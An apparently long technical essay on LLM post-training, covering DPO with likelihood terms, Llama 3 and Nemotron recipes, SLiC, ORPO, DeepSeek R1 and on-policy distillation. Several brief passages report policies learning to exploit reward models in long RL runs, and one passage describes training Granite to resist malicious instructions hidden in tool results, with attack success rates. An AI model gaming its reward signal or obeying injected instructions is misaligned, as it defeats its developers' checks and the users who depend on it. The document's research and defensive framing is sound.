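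Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and both answers in a pair start with a log-probability of −20 under the policy and the reference model. The margin is zero and the DPO loss is 0.69. An update then lowers the preferred answer to −24 and the rejected one to −40. The margin becomes $0.1\times(-4+20) = 1.6$ and the loss falls to 0.18, although the preferred answer is now $e^4$, or about 55, times less probable. A different update from the same starting point might leave the preferred answer at −20 and lower the rejected one to −36. The margin would again be 1.6, so the loss would be the same.

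A likelihood term distinguishes the two updates. If the preferred answer has 20 tokens and the program averages over tokens, a term with weight $\alpha$ adds $1.2\alpha$ to the loss after the first update and $1.0\alpha$ after the second, so the second update has the lower total loss for any positive $\alpha$.

When both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, a, b and c, whose reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. The worst answer, c, does not appear in the data. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever b has probability zero and a has any probability above zero, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between a and c is optimal. If a likelihood term on a is added to the loss, the only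 optimal policy is the one that always chooses a.

That example shows that DPO allows the preferred answer's probability to fall, but not why training would lower it. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a small DPO step would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, which would always make the preferred answer more probable. The fall must therefore come from parameters that the answers share. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace it to the vectors a model uses to represent tokens and contexts.

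A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. A model computes a token's score by multiplying the token's vector by a vector for the context. Let each vector be a single number, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To raise "No" relative to "Never", a DPO step of size one moves the context's number by $-1-(-2) = +1$. If the tokens' numbers stay fixed, this changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires. But if the starting probabilities were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability of "No" drops to 0.51 and that of "Yes" rises to 0.47.

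Razin and colleagues found this effect in real models. They took prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement and ran SFT on the preferred one-word answers. They then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of words. The table gives the preferred word's average probability before training and after its largest drop.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | After | Words that gained |
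|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | No (with a leading space), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same word, but the shifts from "No" to "Yes" and from "Sure" to "Never" reverse the answer. These reversals, which Razin and colleagues call catastrophic, occurred mostly when the preferred and rejected words were close in meaning.

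The same thing can happen with full answers. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Presumably, many pairs contained two refusals, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other and made compliance more likely. Discarding the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. An SFT term raises the probability of one particular refusal, but the pair still pushes down the probability of refusals in general unless it is discarded.

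The decline extends beyond the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected answers in a held-out test set became much less probable after DPO.

### Iterative reasoning preference optimization

The largest measured benefit of a likelihood term comes from mathematics. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, sampled 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from Llama-2-70B-Chat. They compared the final answers with the known ones and built ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution and a wrong one. They then minimised

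$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\cdot\frac{-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the correct solution. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. The trained model generated the pairs for the next iteration and became its reference model. They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

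| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one iteration | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, last iteration | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, adding the likelihood term to DPO raised accuracy by 11.3 points in one iteration. SFT on the same solutions before DPO did not give the same gain, so the benefit depended on likelihood training during DPO. Negative examples also contributed, because SFT alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones. Fresh samples helped too, since a second iteration reached 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first iteration reached 74.8%.

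The other two benchmarks give weaker support. On ARC-Challenge, the combined loss and SFT followed by DPO differ by 1.3 points, or about 15 of 1,172 questions. On MATH, the combined loss beat plain SFT by only 0.9 points, so the likelihood term accounts for most of the first iteration's improvement there.

Pang and colleagues suggest that the likelihood term helps by stopping the correct solutions' probability from falling. This fits the results on GSM8K, where plain DPO lowered that probability. But on ARC-Challenge and MATH, plain DPO raised it slightly and the term still improved accuracy, so preventing a decline cannot be the whole explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that DPO teaches a model to tell good solutions from bad ones without teaching it to write good ones, because the preferred solution may be unlike anything the model would produce. That is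 plausible when the preferred solutions come from other sources, but in Pang and colleagues' experiments the model had written nearly all of them itself.

Pang and colleagues leave open whether the term helps when the answers come from other models, or when a task has no single correct answer. Results on mathematics also conflict. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding the likelihood term to an iterated, multi-turn form of DPO made performance worse, and attributes this to a collapse in the variety of the model's output. Its best model had already had three epochs of SFT, so more likelihood training may have had little to add. But when Pang and colleagues started from a model that had already had SFT on the correct solutions, the combined loss again reached 73.1% on GSM8K. The disagreement remains unexplained, so it is worth testing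 the term in each training recipe.

### Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta replaced the PPO stage of Llama 2 with DPO. Meta found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of how well models follow precise instructions. In each of six rounds of post-training, Meta used a reward model to select the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled answers per prompt, ran SFT on these and other examples, and then ran DPO on recent comparisons. Meta used only pairs in which annotators had rated one answer "better" or "significantly better" than the other, which should have removed some of the near-identical pairs that cause the most trouble.

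Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 and added a likelihood term on the preferred answers, with a coefficient of 0.2, to keep the model's output in the desired format and stop the preferred answers from losing probability. It also removed formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both answers, so the loss raises their probability in one and lowers it in the other. Meta had seen models repeat their last words or stop abruptly when the loss included these tokens. Meta credits both changes with stabilising training but reports no comparison with and without the likelihood term, so its results for Llama 3 show that the term worked at 405B parameters but not how much it contributed.

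Nvidia had used a similar loss a month earlier. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says that under plain DPO the probabilities of both answers fell steadily, even when the preferred answer was good. Long training also raised scores on some benchmarks while lowering them on others. Nvidia added an SFT loss on the preferred answers for these reasons and because other models had written much of the data. To avoid teaching the model to imitate poor answers, it used its reward model to keep only pairs with a high-quality preferred answer.

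Nvidia then ran three rounds of its own method, Reward-aware Preference Optimization, which fits the size of the reward difference between two answers instead of only its sign. Its loss also included a small SFT term, with coefficient $10^{-5}$. The DPO stage had changed most scores by less than a point and raised IFEval from 61.4% to 61.7%. The first round of the new method raised it to 78.2%. Both stages had a likelihood term, so its presence cannot explain the larger gain.

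Likelihood coefficients from different recipes are hard to compare directly. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the preferred answer's log-probability with a weight of $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 for Llama 3. A likelihood coefficient of 0.2 is four times as large if the loss is summed over tokens. If the loss is averaged over an answer of 284 tokens, the mean length in Meta's comparisons, the likelihood term has only about a seventieth of DPO's weight. DPO's weight also falls during training, to 0.017 by the time the margin reaches 1.6, while the likelihood term's weight stays the same. For Nemotron-4, Nvidia searched SFT weights from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, but its $\beta$ was also far smaller, between 0.0003 and 0.003.

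### SLiC and ORPO

Two related losses had a likelihood term from the outset. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), from 2023, combines a ranking loss with a likelihood term on a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, usually one from the SFT data:

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

The ranking loss becomes zero once the preferred answer leads by $\delta$, and from then on only the likelihood term trains the model. In the example, the preferred answer leads by 16 whether the log-probabilities are −24 and −40 or −20 and −36, so with $\delta = 1$ the ranking loss is zero after either update. Razin and colleagues include SLiC's ranking loss among those that depend only on the margin, so it can fail in the same way as DPO. The likelihood term directly raises the probability of the preferred answer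 only if that answer is also the reference answer.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), from 2024, uses no reference model and merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer plus a weighted penalty, $-\log\sigma$ of the log odds ratio between the preferred and rejected answers. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For 20-token answers, the penalty is 0.31 after the update that lowers the probability of both answers and 0.29 after the one that lowers only the rejected answer's. Most of the difference in loss comes from the SFT term, which is 1.2 after the first update and 1.0 after the second. The likelihood term is the main loss in ORPO, whereas Llama 3 adds it to a preference loss.

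### The likelihood term as protection against a wrong reward

The recipes above add the likelihood term for practical reasons. Liu and colleagues derive it from a theoretical one: comparisons leave the reward of many answers uncertain, and a cautious trainer should choose a policy that does well even if the uncertain rewards turn out badly. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of candidate reward functions and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ a baseline policy. Their objective is

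$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(y)-r(y')\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r)\Big\}$$

The inner minimum is over reward functions and finds the one under which the policy does worst relative to the baseline. The last term, the reward model's loss on the comparisons, keeps this reward function consistent with the data. The baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

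Three steps turn this into a practical loss. First, Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to each reward function. The best response is then the KL-penalised optimum $\pi_r$, and the penalised reward it achieves is $\beta\log Z$. Finally, they replace the baseline's reward $r(y')$ with $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, as in the derivation of DPO. The two $\log Z$ terms cancel, and apart from a constant the objective becomes

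$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y')\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)\Big\}$$

This is DPO plus a likelihood loss on text from the baseline policy. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset, the likelihood loss is the same kind of term that Meta and Nvidia used. It changes the direction of DPO's gradient for each pair, whereas changing $\beta$ only rescales that gradient.

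The accompanying theorem compares the learned policy with any policy $\pi$ that one might want to match. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons, $R$ the largest possible reward, and $C$ a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover the answers of $\pi$ and the baseline. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's expected true reward falls short of that of $\pi$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota \;+\; 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

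where $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of $\mathcal{R}$ and with the confidence required. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The data need to cover only good answers, not every bad answer that a policy might exploit, which is a real advantage over guarantees that require full coverage.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, and that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires $\mathcal{R}$ to be compact and to have a property close to convexity. Linear reward functions can satisfy this, but the implicit rewards of a large language model are not guaranteed to. The result also applies to the exact minimum of the loss, whereas developers train for only an epoch or two. Finally, the theorem allows the policy to be any distribution over the reference model's answers,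 so it does not account for shared parameters, which can cause a drop in one answer's probability to lower another's.

The bound also depends strongly on the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, its first part is about 0.08 for 10,000 comparisons when $C^2+1$ and $\iota$ both equal one. With rewards between 0 and 5, the same part exceeds 13 even for a million comparisons, although the shortfall can't be larger than 5. The theorem also sets $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons, far below the 0.1 that Meta used. The theorem therefore supports the form of the loss more than its performance at realistic settings.

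Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two 7B chat models with $\eta = 0.005$. The preferred answers kept a notably higher probability than under DPO. GPT-4 preferred the combined loss's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, but with 150 prompts each, chance could account for either result. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, the scores rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. These differences all favour the likelihood term but are small compared with the gain on GSM8K.

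### Adding other rewards to a preference loss

A developer may also want to train for something that the comparisons do not measure, such as simple language for young students. In RLHF this only requires adding another reward, but DPO has no place for one. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization*, add an RL term to the preference loss to supply it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[e^{A(x,y)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

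$A$ is the advantage, meaning the auxiliary reward minus a small value network's prediction for the prompt. The derivation minimises the forward KL from the policy that would be optimal for the auxiliary reward, because the reverse KL would require sampling from the model. The result is likelihood training on the dataset's existing answers, with weights that depend on the reward. At $\beta = 1$, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, and one with −0.5 gets 0.61. Every weight is positive, so the model is trained to imitate even low-reward answers, though less strongly.

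The experiments used an auxiliary reward that was 95% reading level and 5% freedom from toxic content. The preference loss was KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones for helpfulness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over five models from 1.4B to 13B parameters, the hybrid scored 31.6, compared with 20.2 for KTO, 22.4 for DPO, 29.4 for the SFT models they started from, and 31.7 for an offline version of PPO. The error margins were about 4 points, so the hybrid's gain over SFT is within the error. On the smallest model, KTO and DPO fell from a starting score of 19.3 to 3.1 and 5.9, while the hybrid stayed at 19.2. Most of the hybrid's advantage over KTO and DPO therefore came from not lowering the starting models' scores, as one would expect from a term that keeps imitating the dataset.

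### Use in 2025 and 2026

Atla trained Selene Mini, an 8B model that evaluates other models' answers, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using DPO with a likelihood term (*Atla Selene Mini*, 2025). Atla applied the likelihood term only to the preferred evaluations, tried weights of 0.5 and 1, and chose 1. TRL, an open-source training library, makes the combination easy to reproduce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) gives a TRL setting that adds the DPO and SFT losses with equal weights.

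Yan and colleagues use the likelihood training already inside DPO instead of adding a separate likelihood term. They train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on problems with verifiable rewards, and add a DPO loss that treats 128 expert solutions as preferred and the model's own attempts as rejected. DPO's shrinking weight reduces imitation of the expert solutions as the model learns them, which limits overfitting. The models are small and intended for evaluation and research.

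## Alternating stages in current models

Meta's recipe for Llama 3 repeated SFT and a preference loss six times, with annotators' comparisons as the main source of reward. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, also alternate between likelihood training and RL, but they take much of the reward from automatic checks. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an unusually well-documented example. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the RL loss and the benchmark scores after every stage. It also describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL without SFT.

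### R1-Zero, a model without SFT

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped SFT because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. Human-written solutions often leave out the steps where the writer checks the work or reconsiders an approach, so a model that imitates these solutions has little chance to learn those steps.

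The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, each between markers. A program gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. DeepSeek used no reward model because it had seen policies learn to exploit such models in long RL runs.

At each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. GRPO then computed each answer's advantage from the 16 rewards for the same question:

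$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success gets more than twice the weight. If all 16 get the same reward, the question contributes nothing.

The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's base model did, with 15.6% accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 problems) before RL. Sampling 16 answers yields at least one correct answer about 93% of the time for a problem with that pass rate, but under 2% of the time for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

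After 10,400 steps and 5.3 million sampled answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. On the hardest problems in MATH, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The reasoning grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often, although DeepSeek did not reward length or checking. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200.

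R1-Zero is strong evidence that a large model can learn to reason well without an SFT stage, but weaker evidence that it can do so without demonstrations, because the base model had already learned from some in pretraining. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text contained a large amount of reasoning in mathematics and code, and that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Other developers now put demonstrations into pretraining on purpose, so their base models would learn from demonstrations even if RL followed without an SFT stage. According to NAVER's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on a model for Korean and English, pairs of instructions and responses made up 32.5% of the data in the last of four pretraining stages.

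R1-Zero did poorly at much of what its reward didn't measure. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, it scored 46.6%, while its base model scored 58.6% and DeepSeek-V3, the chat model DeepSeek had built on the same base, scored 86.1%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0%. People also found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer, and after its reasoning it gave only the result, with no explanation.

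When DeepSeek ran RL on a 7B model, the reasoning drifted steadily away from a single language. This is a little surprising in theory, because at the exact optimum of KL-penalised RL, answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference model, so a check that ignores language should not increase the mixing. Adding a reward for consistent language stopped the drift, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Mixed-language reasoning may therefore have been slightly more effective on some problems, in which case the correctness check favoured it. The drift could also have been accidental, since a KL coefficient of 0.001 did little to hold the policy to its original proportions.

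### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek wanted R1 to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability while writing readably and being useful for ordinary requests. It began with SFT on a few thousand examples, which it called cold-start data, so that RL would start from a more readable policy. To make most of these examples, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each problem, kept the correct, readable ones, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. Annotators supplied example rewrites in a conversational style and checked DeepSeek-V3's output. As a result, R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, whereas R1-Zero more often used "we". Guo and colleagues caution that this style reflects DeepSeek's choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

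DeepSeek then ran RL with the same automatic checks as for R1-Zero, plus a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. It set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$, which GRPO shares with PPO, to 10. A good token's probability could rise 11-fold on one batch before its gradient stopped. Clipping put no limit on how far a bad token's probability could fall, because the lower bound on the ratio $\rho$ was $1-10=-9$ and a ratio of probabilities is never negative. DeepSeek found that lower values of $\varepsilon$ cut off the gradient for too many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

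The next stage was SFT again, on about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek produced about 600,000 of them by sampling several answers to each reasoning prompt from the RL-trained model and keeping only the correct ones. It also removed answers whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and some came from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. These general examples made up 22% of the total but only about 6% of the tokens, because they were short.

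DeepSeek ran the second SFT stage on V3-Base, discarding the weights from the first RL stage and keeping only selected answers from the RL-trained model. Meta had done the same with each version of Llama 2-Chat. DeepSeek's second SFT stage was rejection-sampling fine-tuning on off-policy data, because V3-Base had not written the answers.

A final RL stage of 1,700 steps combined both kinds of reward. Automatic checks continued to score the reasoning problems, and for the last 400 steps DeepSeek added general prompts scored by two reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek kept this period short because longer training against the helpfulness model could lead the policy to exploit it.

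The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, Codeforces ratings come from programming contests, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, and ArenaHard is another set of open-ended requests whose answers GPT-4 Turbo judges.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold-start SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Second RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
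| CNMO 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Guo and colleagues describe the cold-start model as partly degraded in reasoning compared with R1-Zero, and attribute this to the small dataset. But the cold-start model had not been through RL. Likelihood training on a few thousand examples raised accuracy on AIME from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps of RL. Once RL had produced this skill, likelihood training passed on most of it with little training.

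The first RL stage raised AIME by 15 points and hardly changed IFEval, as one would expect from rewards that depend only on correctness and language. More surprisingly, the second SFT stage, which started again from the base model and had no reward in its loss, matched or beat the RL-trained model on every benchmark in the table. Keeping only the RL-trained model's correct answers as training data probably helped, as did adding software-engineering data, especially on Aider-Polyglot. Scores fell on some other benchmarks, such as SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where accuracy dropped from 28.2% to 24.9%.

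In the last stage, the largest gains were on the two benchmarks with a GPT-4 judge, 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. These gains may overstate the improvement, because the reward and the test were based on similar standards. DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness reward model on DeepSeek-V3's judgements of paired answers, collected using ArenaHard's prompt format. People's judgements on Chatbot Arena, the public ranking now called LMArena, are better evidence. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there after an adjustment for length and style. Guo and colleagues call the coding and mathematics gains in this stage marginal, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in either of the previous two stages.

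R1 never matched R1-Zero's scores on CNMO or GPQA. Making the reasoning readable may reduce accuracy somewhat, and Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond what human habits allow. R1's own training also used less compute, at 41,000 GPU-hours compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, so its lower scores could be due to either factor or both. The whole project, including 5,000 GPU-hours to create the SFT data, would have cost about $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the base model's pretraining.

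### How pure R1's RL stages are

R1's RL loss contains a clipped policy-gradient term and a KL penalty, but no likelihood term on outside text. R1 is therefore not a hybrid by the stricter test, even though its pipeline alternates between maximum-likelihood training and RL. Calling it "pure RLHF" would also be inaccurate, because automatic checks supplied most of the reward and the helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek-V3 instead of annotators.

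The KL penalty also worked differently from the one in earlier RLHF systems. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged rapid change but not gradual movement away from the SFT model. Suppose each period of 400 steps reached the optimum for its own reference. Starting from $\pi_0$, the policy after $k$ periods would be

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

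which is the optimum of a single run with the coefficient reduced from $\beta$ to $\beta/k$. DeepSeek did this deliberately, because a policy may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

Another difference is hidden in the way GRPO estimates the penalty. For each sampled answer, it computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1$$

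Averaged over samples from the policy, this equals the ordinary KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Its gradient does not. Differentiating the formula for a sampled answer gives $(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Over fresh samples, the first part averages to zero, which leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

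This is the gradient of a likelihood loss on text from the reference model. A program that differentiates the formula as printed therefore applies, on average, the reversed penalty, which counts as a likelihood term under the stricter test.

In practice, R1 is much less of a hybrid than InstructGPT. The coefficient on its KL penalty is small, the reference model is never more than 400 steps old, and the penalty is computed only on answers that the policy generates. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 but the policy's probability has fallen to one in a million, that answer would get an enormous weight if it appeared in a batch, but it almost never would. InstructGPT's PPO-ptx avoids this problem because its pretraining text comes from outside the policy.

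### Recipes from 2026

*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), helps explain why developers alternate stages. A stage can make new behaviour reachable, as the cold start mainly did in R1; reshape behaviour the model already shows, as the RL stages mainly did; or preserve behaviour from an earlier stage, as the large SFT stage mainly did. These labels are approximate, as the survey says of its own classifications, since the cold start changed R1's style as well as giving it a skill.

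Recent models differ in the order of their stages and the source of the reward. The Granite 4.1 model in the table is a research version that Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) trained from the base models in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, not the chat model that IBM released.

| Model | Stages after pretraining | What supplies the reward | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (2025) | RL | Automatic checks | GRPO with a KL penalty, no separate likelihood term |
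| R1 (2025) | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | Automatic checks, with reward models near the end | As for R1-Zero |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | SFT and RL for each specialist, then distillation into one model | Automatic checks, and judgements by the model itself | GRPO, no likelihood term mentioned |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think (2026) | Two rounds of SFT, then RL | Objectives for reasoning, tool use and human preferences | Several RL methods |
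| Granite 4.1 with LLMON (2026) | SFT, five rounds of RL, DPO | A reward model, then preference pairs for DPO | GRPO, no likelihood term mentioned |

The stricter test can be applied only to the first two rows, because only they have a printed loss. The name GRPO alone is not enough to determine the result for the others. DeepSeek says V4's RL settings stayed close to those in its earlier work, which makes a new likelihood term unlikely.

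The Granite experiment shows how the order of stages can matter. Shbita and colleagues wanted the model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents and tool results. They first ran SFT on 4.4 million examples with explicit labels for instructions and data. They then ran five RL stages, one each for reasoning, human preferences and knowledge calibration, and two for mathematics. They feared that these RL stages, which had no objective for resisting such attacks, would weaken the model's resistance, so they ran DPO last, on only about 1,000 preference pairs made from the model's own answers.

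On a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against the finished 8B model and 52.8% against an ordinary chat version of the same size. The finished model's average over six categories of general ability was 1.4 points lower. These figures compare complete recipes that also used different input formats, so they do not isolate the effect of putting DPO last.

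DeepSeek made more changes for V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, each by SFT and then GRPO. Some specialists differed only in how long they reasoned, because DeepSeek trained them with different length penalties. DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that output a single number. For tasks without an automatic check, the policy assesses each answer in writing against a set of criteria, and RL trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring robust and needs few human annotations. A plausible risk is that the policy may not penalise faults in its own answers that it fails to detect.

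### How on-policy distillation works

After training the specialists, DeepSeek had more than ten models and wanted one. It combined them with on-policy distillation. In this method, the model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and another model, called the teacher, reads it. At each position, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and the student's parameters move so that its probabilities come closer to the teacher's. The loss is the reverse KL from student to teacher. For the tokens $v$ that could come next after the prompt and the student's text so far, it is

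$$\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Suppose there are three possible tokens, to which the student gives probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the teacher 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The loss is 0.90. Training lowers it mainly by moving probability from the first token to the third.

The method resembles RL because the student learns from its own text, and the connection can be made exact. Give each complete answer the reward $\beta\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and apply the ordinary KL penalty:

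$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

The reference model terms cancel, leaving the distillation loss with its sign reversed. DPO uses the same reward formula to compute a reward from the policy being trained, whereas here the reward comes from a fixed teacher.

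Earlier systems used this connection by putting $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$ for each sampled token into existing RL code as its advantage. In the three-token example, the advantages are −1.79, 0 and 1.79. The student samples the third token, which has the positive advantage, only one time in ten, so the estimate is noisy. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. For V4, it computes the sum over the entire vocabulary, which removes the noise from sampling the next token, though the student still samples the preceding text.

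Computed this way, the loss also closely resembles the likelihood loss. At each position, the student's target is the teacher's full set of probabilities, and every token in the vocabulary receives a gradient, including tokens the student did not choose. The loss does not measure whether the final answer was correct. An answer of 5,355 tokens, the average length in R1's large SFT dataset, gives the student 5,355 separate targets, while a pass-or-fail check gives one result for the entire answer.

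Distillation can also train the student by maximum likelihood on text the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's 800,000 examples. This minimises the forward KL and, like any SFT on text the model did not write, does not prepare the student for mistakes it makes early in a response. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, which contains those mistakes, so it can learn from the teacher's probabilities how to recover.

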